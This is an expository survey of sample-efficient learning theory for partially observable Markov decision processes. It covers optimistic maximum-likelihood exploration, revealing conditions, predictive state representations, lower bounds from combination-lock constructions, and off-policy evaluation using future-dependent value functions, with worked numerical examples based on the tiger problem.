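A small version of the tiger problem shows how the set shrinks. Suppose only the sensor's accuracy q is unknown, and the agent listens twice in each of 100 episodes. The two readings agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 75 times, the best fit is close to q = 0.85. Taking β = 3 for illustration, the agent keeps accuracies from about 0.76 to 0.91 and rules out 0.65, whose log-likelihood is about 9 below the maximum. If higher accuracy allows a higher value, optimism selects the top of the range. (Accuracies from about 0.09 to 0.24 fit equally well, since listening alone doesn't show whether the readings are correct or reversed.)

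### Why the agent runs out of surprises

The proof that OMLE needs only polynomially many episodes begins with optimism. As long as the true model is in the set, the value that θₖ predicts for πₖ is at least V⋆. The actual loss of πₖ is therefore at most the amount by which θₖ overestimates it:

V⋆ − V(πₖ) ≤ V_{θₖ}(πₖ) − V(πₖ) ≤ H · ‖Pr_{θₖ} − Pr‖₁,

where the last factor is the total absolute difference between the predicted and the true probabilities of episodes under πₖ. So πₖ can be a bad policy only if θₖ is badly wrong about what happens when the agent runs it. Every bad policy is also a surprise, and the data from it count against the models that failed to predict it.

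A standard analysis of maximum likelihood shows that the squared prediction errors of θₖ, summed over all the policies run so far, are at most a constant times β.

Suppose for a moment that there were only d kinds of policy, and that all policies of a kind led to the same experience. After n episodes with one kind, every model in the set would have an error of at most √(β/n) on that kind, leaving out the constant. An error above ε could therefore occur at most β/ε² + 1 times per kind, or

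d(β/ε² + 1) times in all.

With d = 2, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,002 surprises, however many episodes the agent plays.

A POMDP has far more than S policies and histories, but each history's prediction vector is a linear combination of the S columns of Zₕ. If an estimated operator is correct for S linearly independent combinations, it is correct for all of them. Earlier data can fail to cover a new history only if its prediction vector is linearly independent of the earlier ones, which can happen at most S times at each step.

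To turn this into a bound, Liu and colleagues prove an inequality about vectors in d dimensions. In its simplest form, wₖ stands for the error of the model chosen in round k, and xₜ for the direction that the policy of round t explored, with all lengths at most 1. If

Σ_{t<k} |wₖ · xₜ| ≤ √k for every k, then Σ_{t≤k} |wₜ · xₜ| is at most of order d√k,

up to logarithms. The first sum measures how well each model fits earlier policies. The second measures how wrong each model is about its own policy, which is the quantity that limits the regret.

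The revealing condition connects errors in predicting episodes to errors in the operators. Each conversion between the two introduces a factor of order √S/α. In the combination lock with m = 1, α is zero and the left inverse doesn't exist. A model can then be wrong about which action is correct at every step and still predict every failed episode almost perfectly.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after k episodes is at most

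poly(S, A, O, H, 1/α, log(K/δ)) · √k

for every k up to K. The sample complexity is therefore at most a polynomial in the same quantities divided by ε². For OOM-UCB, the guarantee implies regret of order k^(2/3) only, and only if the agent stops exploring at some point and commits to the policy it has found.

With the m-step condition, running πₖ may not be enough, because the actions that separate the states may be ones that πₖ never takes. In each round, the agent therefore plays one episode for every h from 0 to H − m, following πₖ for h steps and choosing at random afterwards. The number of episodes needed becomes

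poly(S, Aᵐ, O, H, 1/α)/ε², up to logarithms.

Liu and colleagues describe this as the first such result for overcomplete POMDPs in which the agent has to explore.

### A step that nobody can do efficiently

Both algorithms assume that the agent can find the best policy under the most favourable model in a large set. Nobody knows how to do this efficiently in general. Even if the set contained a single model, the agent would have to solve the planning problem, which is PSPACE-complete. In fact the set contains infinitely many models, and the likelihood constraint gives it a complicated shape. Liu and colleagues mention the obvious method of checking a fine grid of models one after another. Its worst-case running time is exponential in HS²A + HSO, an expression that equals 120 for a problem with two states, two actions, two observations and ten steps.

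Jin and colleagues give an algorithm that is efficient in both respects when the starting state and all transitions are deterministic. The same actions then always lead to the same state, so the agent can repeat them and average out the noise in the observations. The algorithm requires only that any two individual states have clearly different observation distributions, so it can handle more states than observations. It does not cover the combination lock, which also has deterministic transitions, because the lock's good and bad states look identical.

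For other problems, *Provably Efficient Representation Learning with Tractable Planning in Low-Rank POMDP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search over models with repeated maximum-likelihood fits and an exploration bonus. The method assumes that each fit can be computed when needed, which is closer to what programmers can do with neural networks.

### When past observations determine the state

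A block MDP is an environment with many possible observations, each produced by only one hidden state. A robot's camera, for example, may produce millions of different images in each room, but never the same image in two rooms. One observation then determines the state, and Liu and colleagues remark that such problems are, strictly speaking, fully observable. But the agent doesn't know in advance which images come from the same room.

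Every block MDP is α-revealing with α at least 1/√O. The columns of its emission matrix have no non-zero rows in common, so the singular values are the Euclidean lengths of the columns. Each column contains O probabilities that add up to 1, so its length is at least 1/√O. With a million possible images, this guarantees only α ≥ 0.001, and a bound polynomial in O would be useless even if α were larger. Work on block MDPs therefore usually assumes a limited class of candidate value functions or of candidate decoders, which map observations to states.

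In a window-decodable POMDP, the agent may need the last m observations and the actions between them to determine the current state. For example, one video frame shows where a ball is, but the agent needs a second to tell how fast it is moving. If the agent treats each window as a state, the problem becomes an MDP with at most OᵐAᵐ⁻¹ states at each step. The guaranteed bounds for this setting also grow exponentially with m.

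The revealing condition instead requires the observations that follow a state to provide information about it. Neither condition implies the other. The tiger sensor is 1-step revealing with α = 0.7, but no number of noisy readings determines the tiger's position with certainty. Conversely, suppose that the starting state is fixed, each later state is the agent's previous action, and the sensor is always blank. The agent then always knows the state, but its later observations don't depend on that state. The combination lock meets both conditions, but only with m = H.

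Exact decoding is a strong requirement. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, assume only that the influence of old history fades. The agent again treats windows as states, but this is now an approximation, because the next observation also depends on what happened before the window. Data from the original POMDP therefore don't quite match the model the agent wants to estimate. Jordan and Kamgarpour show that the same fading that makes short windows adequate also makes distant parts of one long run nearly independent, so they can bound how much data the estimate needs from a single run, without restarting the environment.

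### Predictive state representations

The operators describe an environment through its observations alone. Predictive state representations (PSRs), which Littman and Sutton introduced in 2001, also drop the hidden states from the definition. A test is a sequence of future actions and observations, and its probability after a given history is the chance of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A set of tests is a core set if every other test's probability is a fixed linear function of the probabilities of the tests in the set. The agent's state is the list of these core probabilities.

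In the tiger problem, the two possible next readings form a core set as long as the agent only listens. After one "left" reading, the predictive state is (0.745, 0.255), and after two it is about (0.83, 0.17). The agent can convert either state into a belief, but it doesn't need to.

The rank of a PSR is the dimension of the space that its predictive states span. For a POMDP it is at most S, because the probability of a test after a history is

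Σₛ Pr(test | s) · Pr(s | history).

Low rank alone doesn't make learning easy. The combination lock is hard to learn even though its rank is at most two, since it has only two states at each step. Chen, Bai and Mei (2022), in *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability*, identify a condition that makes learning easier. A PSR is B-stable with parameter Λ if, whenever two predictive states differ by a small amount, their predictions for the rest of the episode differ by at most Λ times that amount under any policy, with both differences measured in specially chosen norms. This prevents a small error in the predictive state from causing a large error in those predictions.

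B-stability covers the separate conditions. An α-revealing POMDP, in one or m steps, is B-stable with Λ at most √S/α, and a window-decodable one is B-stable with Λ = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that OMLE learns any B-stable PSR from a number of episodes that grows as Λ²/ε², times polynomial factors and a factor for the number of action sequences in the core tests. That last factor introduces the exponential dependence on m. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* had earlier given the first polynomial guarantee for competing with the best policy in a PSR, but its regularity condition is narrower and doesn't cover window-decodable problems without further assumptions.

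Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues (2022) independently reach a similar class of PSRs in *Optimistic MLE* and extend the result to continuous observations, such as a reading with Gaussian noise. The number of episodes needed then depends on the complexity of the model class instead of the number of observations. They also state the argument about surprises as a general condition: if the model chosen in each round fits the data from all earlier policies, its errors in predicting the results of the policy chosen with it must add up slowly over the rounds. OMLE can learn any problem that meets this condition, whether or not its state is hidden.

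### When a good fit means the right parameters

OMLE can find a good policy even when its estimates of T and Z are wrong. With correct estimates, an agent can also plan for a new reward or starting distribution, and track its belief in a problem that never restarts. In *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026) ask when a near-best likelihood guarantees nearly correct estimates. State names are arbitrary, so estimates count as correct if they match the true T and Z after the states are relabelled.

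They consider one long run of n steps. For problems with S ≤ O, they need four assumptions:

- The emission matrix is α-revealing.
- The transition matrix of every action has full rank, with its smallest singular value bounded away from zero. Otherwise some differences between beliefs would disappear in a single step.
- The agent chooses its actions from the current observation only, and gives each action at least some fixed probability.
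- Under this policy, the environment keeps returning to every state and forgets where it started.

For n large enough, any model whose log-likelihood is within G of the true model's then has errors in T and Z of order

√((G + d log(On) + log(1/δ))/n),

where d = (AS + 1)(S − 1) + S(O − 1) is the number of free parameters. It makes no difference how the agent found the model.

In the proof, a small likelihood gap first implies that the model predicts single observations and pairs of successive observations well along the run. The assumptions ensure that the beliefs along the run vary enough in every direction that a wrong table, even if it predicts correctly for one belief, can't do so for all of them.

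When there are more states than observations, the natural counterpart of the first assumption is an m-step condition and a policy that regularly plays the informative action sequences. Zhang and colleagues also require any two states to have different observation distributions. Even so, they construct POMDPs in which estimating the tables to an accuracy of order 1/S takes a number of observations exponential in S. In these examples, future observations separate the states, but past observations hardly do. After almost any history, certain combinations of states are nearly impossible to tell apart. If past observations separate the states as well, a polynomial number of observations is enough. The guarantee for OMLE does not require this, so recovering the tables can be much harder than finding a good policy. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether near-optimal behaviour requires the tables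 in problems that never restart.

The assumption that every action has a full-rank transition matrix excludes many standard examples. In the usual version of the tiger problem, opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door again, whatever its position was. The transition matrix for this action has rank one. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, require less. They arrange the probabilities of combined histories and tests in a large table, with a row for each history and a column for each test. If histories and tests are both varied enough to separate the states, the rank of this table equals the number of hidden states, so the agent doesn't need to know S beforehand. Factoring the table gives a PSR whose update matrices equal

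P D(o) T(a) P⁻¹, up to conventions,

for some unknown invertible matrix P that is the same for all actions and observations. Predictions don't depend on P, but the tables do. To find it, Shaw and colleagues pool the observations from all actions that do have full-rank transitions. In the tiger problem, listening is such an action and it distinguishes the two positions, so the agent can recover the whole model.

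If several states produce the same observations under all of these actions, the method recovers only the transitions between groups of such states. Shaw and colleagues show that this limit is unavoidable, using an example of two POMDPs. The two have different transitions within a group but give the same probability to every possible sequence of observations, so no amount of data of this kind is enough to distinguish them.

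Their guarantee assumes unlimited data from random actions that keep visiting every state, so it doesn't address exploration, the problem that OOM-UCB and OMLE solve with optimism.

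## How many episodes learning still takes when observations are informative

An agent can learn an α-revealing POMDP from a polynomial number of episodes, but a polynomial can still be very large. Chen and colleagues, in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, ask how much of that cost is unavoidable. When the state is visible and total rewards lie between 0 and 1, learning takes about SAH/ε² episodes. When each observation gives only faint information about the state, they prove a lower bound of order

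(SAH/ε²) · (√O/α²).

With 100 possible observations and α = 0.005, the extra factor is 400,000.

### The best known bounds

Chen and colleagues compare their lower bounds with the best upper bounds they know of. The table omits constants, logarithms and powers of H. K is the number of episodes over which regret adds up. The table assumes that O is at least of order SA and that trying every action sequence would take even longer.

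| | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes, single-step | S²OA/(α²ε²) | S√O·A/(α²ε²) |
| Episodes, m-step (m ≥ 2) | S²OAᵐ/(α²ε²) | (S^1.5 + SA)√O·Aᵐ⁻¹/(α²ε²) |
| Regret, single-step | √(S²O²AK/α²) | √(S√O·AK/α²) |
| Regret, m-step (m ≥ 2) | (S²OAᵐ/α²)^(1/3) · K^(2/3) | (S√O·Aᵐ/α²)^(1/3) · K^(2/3) |

Here α is defined so that an error in the distribution of observations, measured as a total absolute difference, grows by a factor of at most 1/α when the agent converts it into an error in the belief. This differs slightly from the singular value used for OMLE, but both definitions give 0.7 for the tiger sensor.

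The upper bounds on episodes come from the general analysis of B-stable PSRs. One factor of S is the rank, which limits how many times the agent can meet a history unlike all earlier ones. Aᵐ accounts for the action sequences it may have to try, and 1/α² accounts for the growth of errors. The last factor is the logarithm of the effective number of candidate models, which is about the number of entries in the transition and emission tables, H(S²A + SO). When O is at least SA, the emission tables dominate, and multiplying their SO term by the rank gives S · SO = S²O.

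In the single-step case, the upper bound on episodes scales with S²O and the lower bound with S√O, so they differ by a factor of S√O. With 10 states and 100 observations, S²O is 10,000 and S√O is 100, so the number of episodes an agent needs could be anywhere from the lower bound to 100 times that. The gap also grows with the horizon H, because the upper bound contains H³ and the lower bound only H. A horizon of 20 multiplies the gap by another 400.

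The upper and lower bounds scale the same way with α and ε. Halving either one quadruples the number of episodes needed, and no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Chen and colleagues also improve the upper bound on single-step regret, which now grows as 1/α, where the previous best grew as 1/α².

### What was known before

Liu and colleagues had proved two lower bounds. One is for the lock whose sensor shows the state with probability α. Unless the agent tries every sequence, it needs at least on the order of 1/(αH) episodes. This is because in 1/(2αH) episodes it receives fewer than 1/(2α) readings before the last steps, and with probability at least 1/5 all of them are blank, in which case it can only guess. But for α = 0.01 and H = 21, 1/(αH) is about five, whereas finding the combination one step at a time takes about 2,000 episodes.

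The other bound, of order Aᵐ⁻¹, comes from a combination lock with m steps, which is m-step revealing with α at least 1, so even a large α doesn't remove the exponential growth with m. With four actions and m = 6, Aᵐ⁻¹ is 1,024.

Visible-state problems are special cases of revealing POMDPs, so their lower bounds apply too. MDPs contribute a term of order HSA/ε² when S ≤ O. Contextual bandits, in which the agent sees one of O contexts and makes a single choice, contribute OA/ε². The lower bound adds these terms, while the upper bound multiplies its factors. Before the work of Chen and colleagues, the known lower bounds did not rule out an algorithm that used extra episodes once to make up for a weak sensor and then learned as fast as if the state were visible.

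### A lock with a faint signal

To obtain a product, Chen and colleagues put the tree from Domingues and colleagues' lower bound in front of a combination lock. In the single-step version, an episode runs as follows:

1. The agent starts at the root of a binary tree. It can see its position in the tree, and it can wait or walk down to a leaf.
2. Any action at a leaf other than waiting takes the agent into the lock. One combination of step, leaf and action leads to the lock's good state with probability ε. Every other entrance leads to the bad state.
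3. In the lock, only a secret sequence of actions keeps the agent in the good state.
4. At the last step, the good state pays 1 with probability ¾ and the bad state with probability ¼. An agent that has waited at the root throughout receives (1 + ε)/4.

With ε = 0.1, waiting is worth 0.275. Taking the right entrance and then following the secret sequence is worth 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.3, and any other way of entering the lock is worth 0.25. In a reference version of the environment, no entrance leads to the good state, so waiting is best. To choose well in both cases, the agent has to find out whether any entrance leads to the good state.

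The final reward helps only if the agent has played the entire secret sequence. Otherwise it must rely on the sensor inside the lock, which emits one of N symbols, where N is of order O. In the bad state, all symbols are equally likely. In the good state, the symbols form pairs, and in each pair one symbol has probability (1 + σ)/N and the other (1 − σ)/N. The agent doesn't know which symbol in each pair is more likely. Since σ is about 2α, the symbols in the good state are almost uniformly distributed when α is small.

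Even the special entrance leads to the good state only with probability ε. The first readings after it therefore have probabilities (1 ± η)/N, where η = εσ. The agent has to distinguish this distribution from the uniform one for each of roughly SAH entrances.

### Testing whether readings are uniform

If the agent knew which symbol in each pair was more likely, it could count those symbols. They would make up (1 + η)/2 of the readings instead of half, and the agent could detect the difference with on the order of 1/η² readings.

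Without this knowledge, the agent can count how often two readings match. Two draws from the uniform distribution match with probability 1/N, and two draws from the tilted one with probability (1 + η²)/N. Since n readings form about n²/2 pairs, the tilt adds about n²η²/(2N) matches. The number of matches varies by chance by about n/√(2N). The extra matches stand out once

n ≥ √(2N)/η², approximately.

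With 100 symbols and η = 0.1, 3,000 readings from the uniform distribution produce about 44,985 matching pairs of readings, with a standard deviation of 211. The tilted distribution produces about 450 more, a difference of roughly two standard deviations. If the agent already knew the directions, 400 readings would give an equally clear result. The agent would need about 20,000 readings to work out the direction of each of the 50 symbol pairs to the same standard.

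The square root of O thus reflects the number of samples needed to detect an unknown pattern, which is smaller than the number needed to learn it. Paninski proved in 2008 that even the best possible test needs on the order of √N/η² samples, the same order as counting matches.

The lower bound must also hold for an agent that chooses its actions in the light of earlier readings. Chen and colleagues handle this with Ingster's method, which compares the reference environment with an average over all patterns. Write a pattern as a list of N/2 signs μᵢ, each +1 or −1, and draw a second pattern μ′ independently. The evidence from one reading is then of order

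η² · |Σᵢ μᵢμ′ᵢ| / (N/2).

For a single known pattern, μ′ equals μ, so the sum is N/2 and the evidence per reading is η². For two independent patterns, the agreements and disagreements nearly cancel, so the sum is typically about √(N/2) and the evidence per reading shrinks to about η²/√(N/2).

A longer lock doesn't give the agent many more useful readings. In the reference environment, the readings contain no hint about the secret sequence, so the agent can only guess which actions to take. With three actions, an episode that uses a given entrance provides on average at most 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5 readings before the first wrong guess.

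Substituting η ≈ 2αε gives √O/(α²ε²) tries per entrance, up to constants, and multiplying by SAH entrances gives the single-step lower bound. The factors 1/α² and 1/ε² multiply because the signal is both weak and rarely present. With deterministic transitions, the signal would always be present after the right actions. The number of episodes needed by Jin and colleagues' algorithm for that case depends on α and ε only through the larger of 1/α² and 1/ε². For α = ε = 0.01, that maximum is 10,000, compared with 100 million for the product.

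The construction also shows that counting policies can underestimate the difficulty of learning. The best policy depends on the entrance and the secret sequence but not on the pattern of symbols, so the logarithm of the number of candidate policies doesn't involve O, yet the number of episodes needed grows with √O. Chen and colleagues use this to show a limit on a general class of guarantees, which multiply a measure of how hard exploration is by the logarithm of the number of candidate models. The number of candidate policies cannot, in general, replace the number of models in these guarantees.

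### When the agent has to pay to see the state

In a single-step revealing POMDP, every observation is informative whatever the agent does, but under the m-step condition, the only informative action sequences may be ones that earn little reward. Chen and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound on regret. In their m-step lock, ordinary observations are blank. At certain steps the agent can take a revealing action, which produces one reading from the N symbols and then ends the agent's chance of any reward in that episode. Waiting at the root would have earned at least ¼, so each reading adds at least ¼ to the regret. Choosing a wrong entrance without taking a reading adds only order ε.

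Let B stand for S√O·Aᵐ/α², leaving out H and constants. To find the special entrance, the agent needs about B/ε² readings, which cost about B/ε² in total. If it takes fewer, it risks losing about ε in each of K episodes, or εK. The hardest ε is the one that makes these two losses equal:

B/ε² = εK, so ε = (B/K)^(1/3), and the regret is about B^(1/3) · K^(2/3).

In the single-step lock, the agent gets readings just by entering, so exploring loses about ε of reward per episode instead of ¼. Setting B/ε equal to εK, as before, then gives √(BK).

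Suppose K is a million times B. The average loss per episode is then about 0.01 in the m-step case and 0.001 in the single-step case. To halve the average loss, the agent needs eight times as many episodes in the m-step case, but only four times as many in the single-step case. (An agent that can guess the whole secret sequence may escape the K^(2/3) rate, but at a cost exponential in the horizon.)

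An agent can achieve the K^(2/3) rate by running the m-step version of OMLE for a limited number of episodes and then committing to the policy it has found. The lower bound shows that no other way of mixing exploration with earning reward improves on this rate for all m-step problems.

The factor Aᵐ has three sources. The agent has A choices, up to a constant, at the entrance. It must then get m − 2 actions of the secret sequence right before its next opportunity to reveal the state. At that point it must choose from a set of revealing actions whose size is proportional to A, and only one of them works. The product is A · Aᵐ⁻² · A = Aᵐ.

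A different version of the lock shows that the number of episodes can also grow faster with the number of hidden states than it does in an MDP. Chen and colleagues replace the single lock with a number of parallel locks proportional to S, which share one secret sequence but have different emission probabilities. Recognising progress is then at least as hard as testing uniformity over on the order of SO elements, which takes √(SO)/(α²ε²) readings. The tree contributes another factor of S, so the number of episodes grows at least as S^1.5, compared with S when states are visible. Its bound has one factor of A fewer than the other lock's, so it is stronger only when √S is larger than A. Chen and colleagues prove the S^1.5 growth only for m ≥ 2.

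### Where the theorems apply

All three theorems require at least three actions. The two bounds on episodes apply to algorithms that succeed with probability at least ¾ in every environment in the family.

| | Episodes, single-step | Episodes, m-step | Regret, m-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and observations | O ≥ S ≥ 5 | O ≥ S ≥ 10 | O ≥ S ≥ 8 |
| Horizon H, at least | 4 log₂ S | 8 log₂ S + 2m | 8 log₂ S + 2m |
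| α, at most | 1/(5H) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ε, at most | 0.01 | 0.01 | not applicable |

The limit on α is strictest in the single-step case, where a horizon of 20 requires α ≤ 0.01. The agent can collect a reading at every step, and the proof needs the total evidence from an episode's H steps to stay weak. In the m-step lock, an episode provides only one reading, so α can be larger. The tiger sensor, with α = 0.7, is outside both ranges. For sensors this good, the theorems do not rule out learning nearly as fast as with visible states.

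The condition O ≥ S excludes overcomplete problems, where S > O, which are the main reason for using several steps. For these problems, the bounds still hold with O in place of S. For the m-step case, Chen and colleagues sketch a tree that encodes each position as a sequence of m observations, which would extend the results to S ≤ Oᵐ.

Each bound on episodes also has a cap of order SA^(H/2)·H/ε², because an agent can ignore the sensor and guess the secret sequence. The constants are small as well. With 9 states, 81 observations, three actions, a horizon of 20 and α of about 0.012, the proof shows that an algorithm needs at least 18,000 episodes for an error below 0.01, while the main term without its constant is about 3 × 10¹¹. The theorems are therefore much more useful for understanding how the number of episodes grows than for estimating how many a particular problem requires.

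In the m-step case, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of A√(SO) or S√O, whichever is smaller, which is about 95 for 10 states, 100 observations and three actions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the factor of A comes from the analysis. The factor √(SO) can't come from their locks, because an algorithm designed for them, which tries every entrance and tests the readings for uniformity, needs only about S^1.5·√O·Aᵐ/(α²ε²) episodes. Either some other family of environments is harder, or a better algorithm exists for all environments.

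*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends the upper bounds to an agent facing an adversary that responds to its behaviour. Without the adversary, the paper's regret bound reduces to the familiar √K form. The bound still includes the number of entries in the transition and emission tables, which is the source of the extra factors of S and O in the older upper bounds.

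It is also unknown how much stronger the m-step condition must be to bring regret back down to √K. Chen and colleagues suggest requiring every sequence of m − 1 actions to reveal the state, so that the agent could learn while playing its best policy, but they leave open whether this would be enough.

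## Evaluating a policy from another policy's data

Running a policy is an easy way to find out how good it is, but it may be too risky. A hospital won't try an unproven treatment policy on patients just to measure its value, but it may have thousands of records from its current policy. Off-policy evaluation uses such records. Given n episodes from a logging policy π′, the evaluator estimates the value V(π) of a different policy π, the target policy, without running any new episodes.

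The results below assume that the logging policy based its choices only on what the log contains. If doctors also acted on something they saw but did not record, the data are confounded and require other methods. The results also assume that the evaluator knows the logging policy's action probabilities and that none is below 1/C_A. A policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability has C_A = 2.

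### From state visits to whole histories

When the state is visible, the logging policy only has to visit what the target policy visits. Let d_π(s, a) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at a given step. If

d_π(s, a) / d_π′(s, a) ≤ C

for every state, action and step, then a number of episodes polynomial in C and H is enough. The evaluator works backwards from the last step, as in planning, and makes some error at each step. The error in the final value is the sum of these one-step errors, averaged over the states that the target policy visits. Each average is at most C times the corresponding average over the logged visits, which the data keep small. The errors therefore add up over the episode, but the ratios don't multiply.

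Suppose the state is just the agent's last action, left or right. The logging policy acts at random and the target policy always goes left. After the first step, each combination of state and action occurs a quarter of the time under the logging policy, while the target policy is always in the left state and going left. The ratio for that combination is therefore 4, however long the episode is.

If the evaluator handles hidden state by treating the history as the state, the ratio of visits becomes the ratio of the probabilities of whole histories, as Zhang and Jiang (2024) point out in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*. This is the product of one-step action ratios that importance sampling uses as a weight. For the policy that always goes left, it is 2²⁰, or about a million, after 20 steps. The ratio is this large even though the policy ignores the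 past, because the evaluator still needs the whole history to make the next observation depend only on the current "state" and action.

### Letting the future stand in for the state

Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, avoid whole-history ratios for memoryless target policies. The value of such a policy from step h onwards depends only on the hidden state at that step. Call it Vₕ(s). The evaluator can't compute Vₕ(sₕ) for a logged episode, because the log doesn't show sₕ, but it does show what happened afterwards. Let

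fₕ = (oₕ, aₕ, …, o_H)

be the logged future from step h. A future-dependent value function g assigns a number to every future such that

E_π′[g(fₕ) | sₕ = s] = Vₕ(s) for every state s.

The number for a single future may be far from the true value, but the average over the futures that follow a given state is correct.

As a small example, take the tiger sensor with one reading left, and suppose that the target policy is worth 1 if the tiger is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. The function has to satisfy

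0.85 g(left) + 0.15 g(right) = 1 and 0.15 g(left) + 0.85 g(right) = 0,

so g(left) ≈ 1.21 and g(right) ≈ −0.21. With a sensor that is correct 55% of the time, the solution is 5.5 and −4.5. The less the future reveals about the state, the more g has to exaggerate, and the noisier the estimate becomes.

To find g from data, the evaluator needs an equation that doesn't mention the hidden state. Write wₕ = π(aₕ | oₕ)/π′(aₕ | oₕ) for the action ratio at a single step, and define the residual

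eₕ = wₕ · (rₕ + g(fₕ₊₁)) − g(fₕ).

If g is a future-dependent value function, the residual averages zero in every hidden state. This is the usual Bellman equation, which says that the value now equals the next reward plus the value afterwards. Let pₕ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁) be the past before step h. When the logging policy is memoryless, the past affects the future only through the hidden state, so the residual also averages zero after every past:

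E_π′[eₕ | pₕ] = 0.

The evaluator can check this equation against the log. Uehara and colleagues compare the past to an instrumental variable in economics, an observable quantity that helps identify a relationship involving something unobserved.

A direct approach would choose g to make the squared residuals small, but this would also penalise the random variation between individual episodes. Uehara and colleagues therefore add a second function ξ, which looks for pasts after which the residual doesn't average out. In the finite-horizon form that Zhang and Jiang use, the evaluator minimises over g the maximum over ξ of

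Σₕ average of [eₕ ξ(pₕ) − ½ ξ(pₕ)²].

The best ξ is the expected residual given each past, and the maximum is half the mean square of that expected residual. The estimate of V(π) is the average of g(f₁) over the logged episodes. Each residual contains only one action ratio.

The answer is correct if futures carry enough information about the state for g to exist, pasts carry enough for the observable equation to imply the hidden one, and the logging policy reaches the hidden states that the target policy reaches. For finitely many states, the first two conditions hold if the table of future probabilities in each state and the table of joint probabilities of states and pasts both have rank S. The evaluator can often use short pasts and futures, but the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with their length.

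Uehara and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, after adding noise to the four numbers that describe the state. Each log contained 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, and they ran the experiment with 100 random seeds. Their method, which used three past steps and one future step, had a smaller mean squared error than importance sampling and than a version that treated the noisy observation as the state.

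### Belief coverage and outcome revealing

The action ratios no longer multiply, but the function g could be exponentially large, which would cancel the gain. Zhang and Jiang show that two natural ways of constructing g have this problem. One multiplies the logged reward by the remaining action ratios, which reintroduces the importance weights.

The other solves the linear equations for g with an ordinary pseudo-inverse. The bound on g then depends on the smallest singular value of the matrix U, which has a row for each future f, a column for each state s, and entries Pr_π′(f | s). This singular value can be tiny even when the future reveals the state perfectly. Suppose 20 irrelevant coin flips come before an observation that identifies the state. Each possible future then has a probability of about one in a million, and the smallest singular value is about 0.001.

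Zhang and Jiang correct for this by giving more weight to rare futures. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the row sums of U, and define

Σ_F = Uᵀ D⁻¹ U.

The matrix Σ_F shows how well someone could guess the state from the future. Suppose we draw a state uniformly at random, generate a future from it, and draw a guess from the posterior distribution of the state given that future. If the logging policy is memoryless, the entry in row i and column j is the probability of guessing i when the state is j. In the coin-flip example, every guess is right and Σ_F is the identity matrix.

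Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs*, turn this into a condition called multi-step outcome revealing:

‖Σ_F⁻¹‖₁ ≤ C_F at every step before the last,

where ‖·‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column. Single-step outcome revealing is the same condition for the current observation alone, with the emission matrix in place of U and a constant C_O. For the tiger sensor, a guess based on one reading is correct with probability 0.745, and C_O is about 2.0. Two readings in a row raise the probability to 0.83 and lower the constant to about 1.5. At 55% accuracy, C_O is 100.

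The outcome-revealing condition excludes environments in which different states, or different mixtures of states, lead to nearly the same futures under the logging policy. The single-step version also excludes every problem with more states than observations.

The other condition is about the past. Let b(pₕ) be the belief about the state at step h before the agent sees oₕ. Belief coverage requires the matrix

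Σ_B = E_π′[b(pₕ) b(pₕ)ᵀ]

to have a smallest eigenvalue of at least 1/C_B. The logged beliefs must then vary in every direction. This excludes logging policies that never reach some state, and also those whose pasts always leave two states in the same proportion. If an agent has not yet listened for the tiger, its belief is always 50–50 and the smallest eigenvalue is zero. After one reading it is 0.245, so C_B is about 4.1. (At the first step there is no past and both policies have the same belief, so the evaluator doesn't need the condition there.)

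A combination lock with random logging violates both conditions. With 20 binary actions, the first good state differs from a bad one only in futures that contain the rest of the combination, and C_F is 2²⁰. The logging policy also rarely reaches the later good states, so C_B is also exponential.

Belief coverage makes the exponential history weights unnecessary. In the equations for g, the past matters only through the belief, so the evaluator can use any weights that give the logged beliefs the right average. Suppose that the logging policy is equally likely to be in either of two states, that the past contains one reading with 85% accuracy, and that the target policy would be in the first state 70% of the time. A weight of about 1.57 on pasts that point to the first state and 0.43 on the others is enough, since

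½ × 1.57 × 0.85 + ½ × 0.43 × 0.15 ≈ 0.70.

The weights depend on how far the average beliefs differ and not on how many steps led to them.

Both conditions, as stated, describe only the logging policy, so they work for any target policy. The 2024 versions are less demanding because they take the target policy into account. For belief coverage, the logged beliefs only need to cover the direction of the target's average belief. If the past always reveals the state, this version reduces to an average squared ratio of state visits, which is close to the condition for visible states.

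### Which cases have polynomial guarantees

For memoryless policies, the two conditions are enough. Given a list of N candidate models that includes the true one, the 2025 paper derives a bound of order

H⁴ C_F² C_B² C_A log(N/δ)/ε² episodes

from the earlier results. It does not depend on the number of possible observations, except through the list of models.

Target policies with memory are harder to evaluate because their value doesn't depend only on the hidden state. If the policy uses the last m steps, the function g has to depend on them too, and the logging policy must cover combinations of states and recent histories. The number of these combinations grows exponentially with m. Zhang and Jiang call this the curse of memory.

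In the 2025 paper, Zhang and Jiang ask when a polynomial number of episodes is enough to evaluate such targets. They compare model-free methods, which query the target policy only on logged histories, with a method that fits a model and simulates the target policy in it. In the table, "yes" means polynomially many episodes are enough given belief coverage, action coverage and the form of outcome revealing in the column heading.

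| Logging policy | Target policy | Method | Single-step revealing | Multi-step revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Memoryless | Model-free | Yes | Yes |
| Memoryless | Memoryless | Fitted model | Yes | Yes |
| Memoryless | History-dependent | Model-free | No | No |
| Memoryless | History-dependent | Fitted model | Yes | Yes |
| History-dependent | History-dependent | Model-free | No | No |
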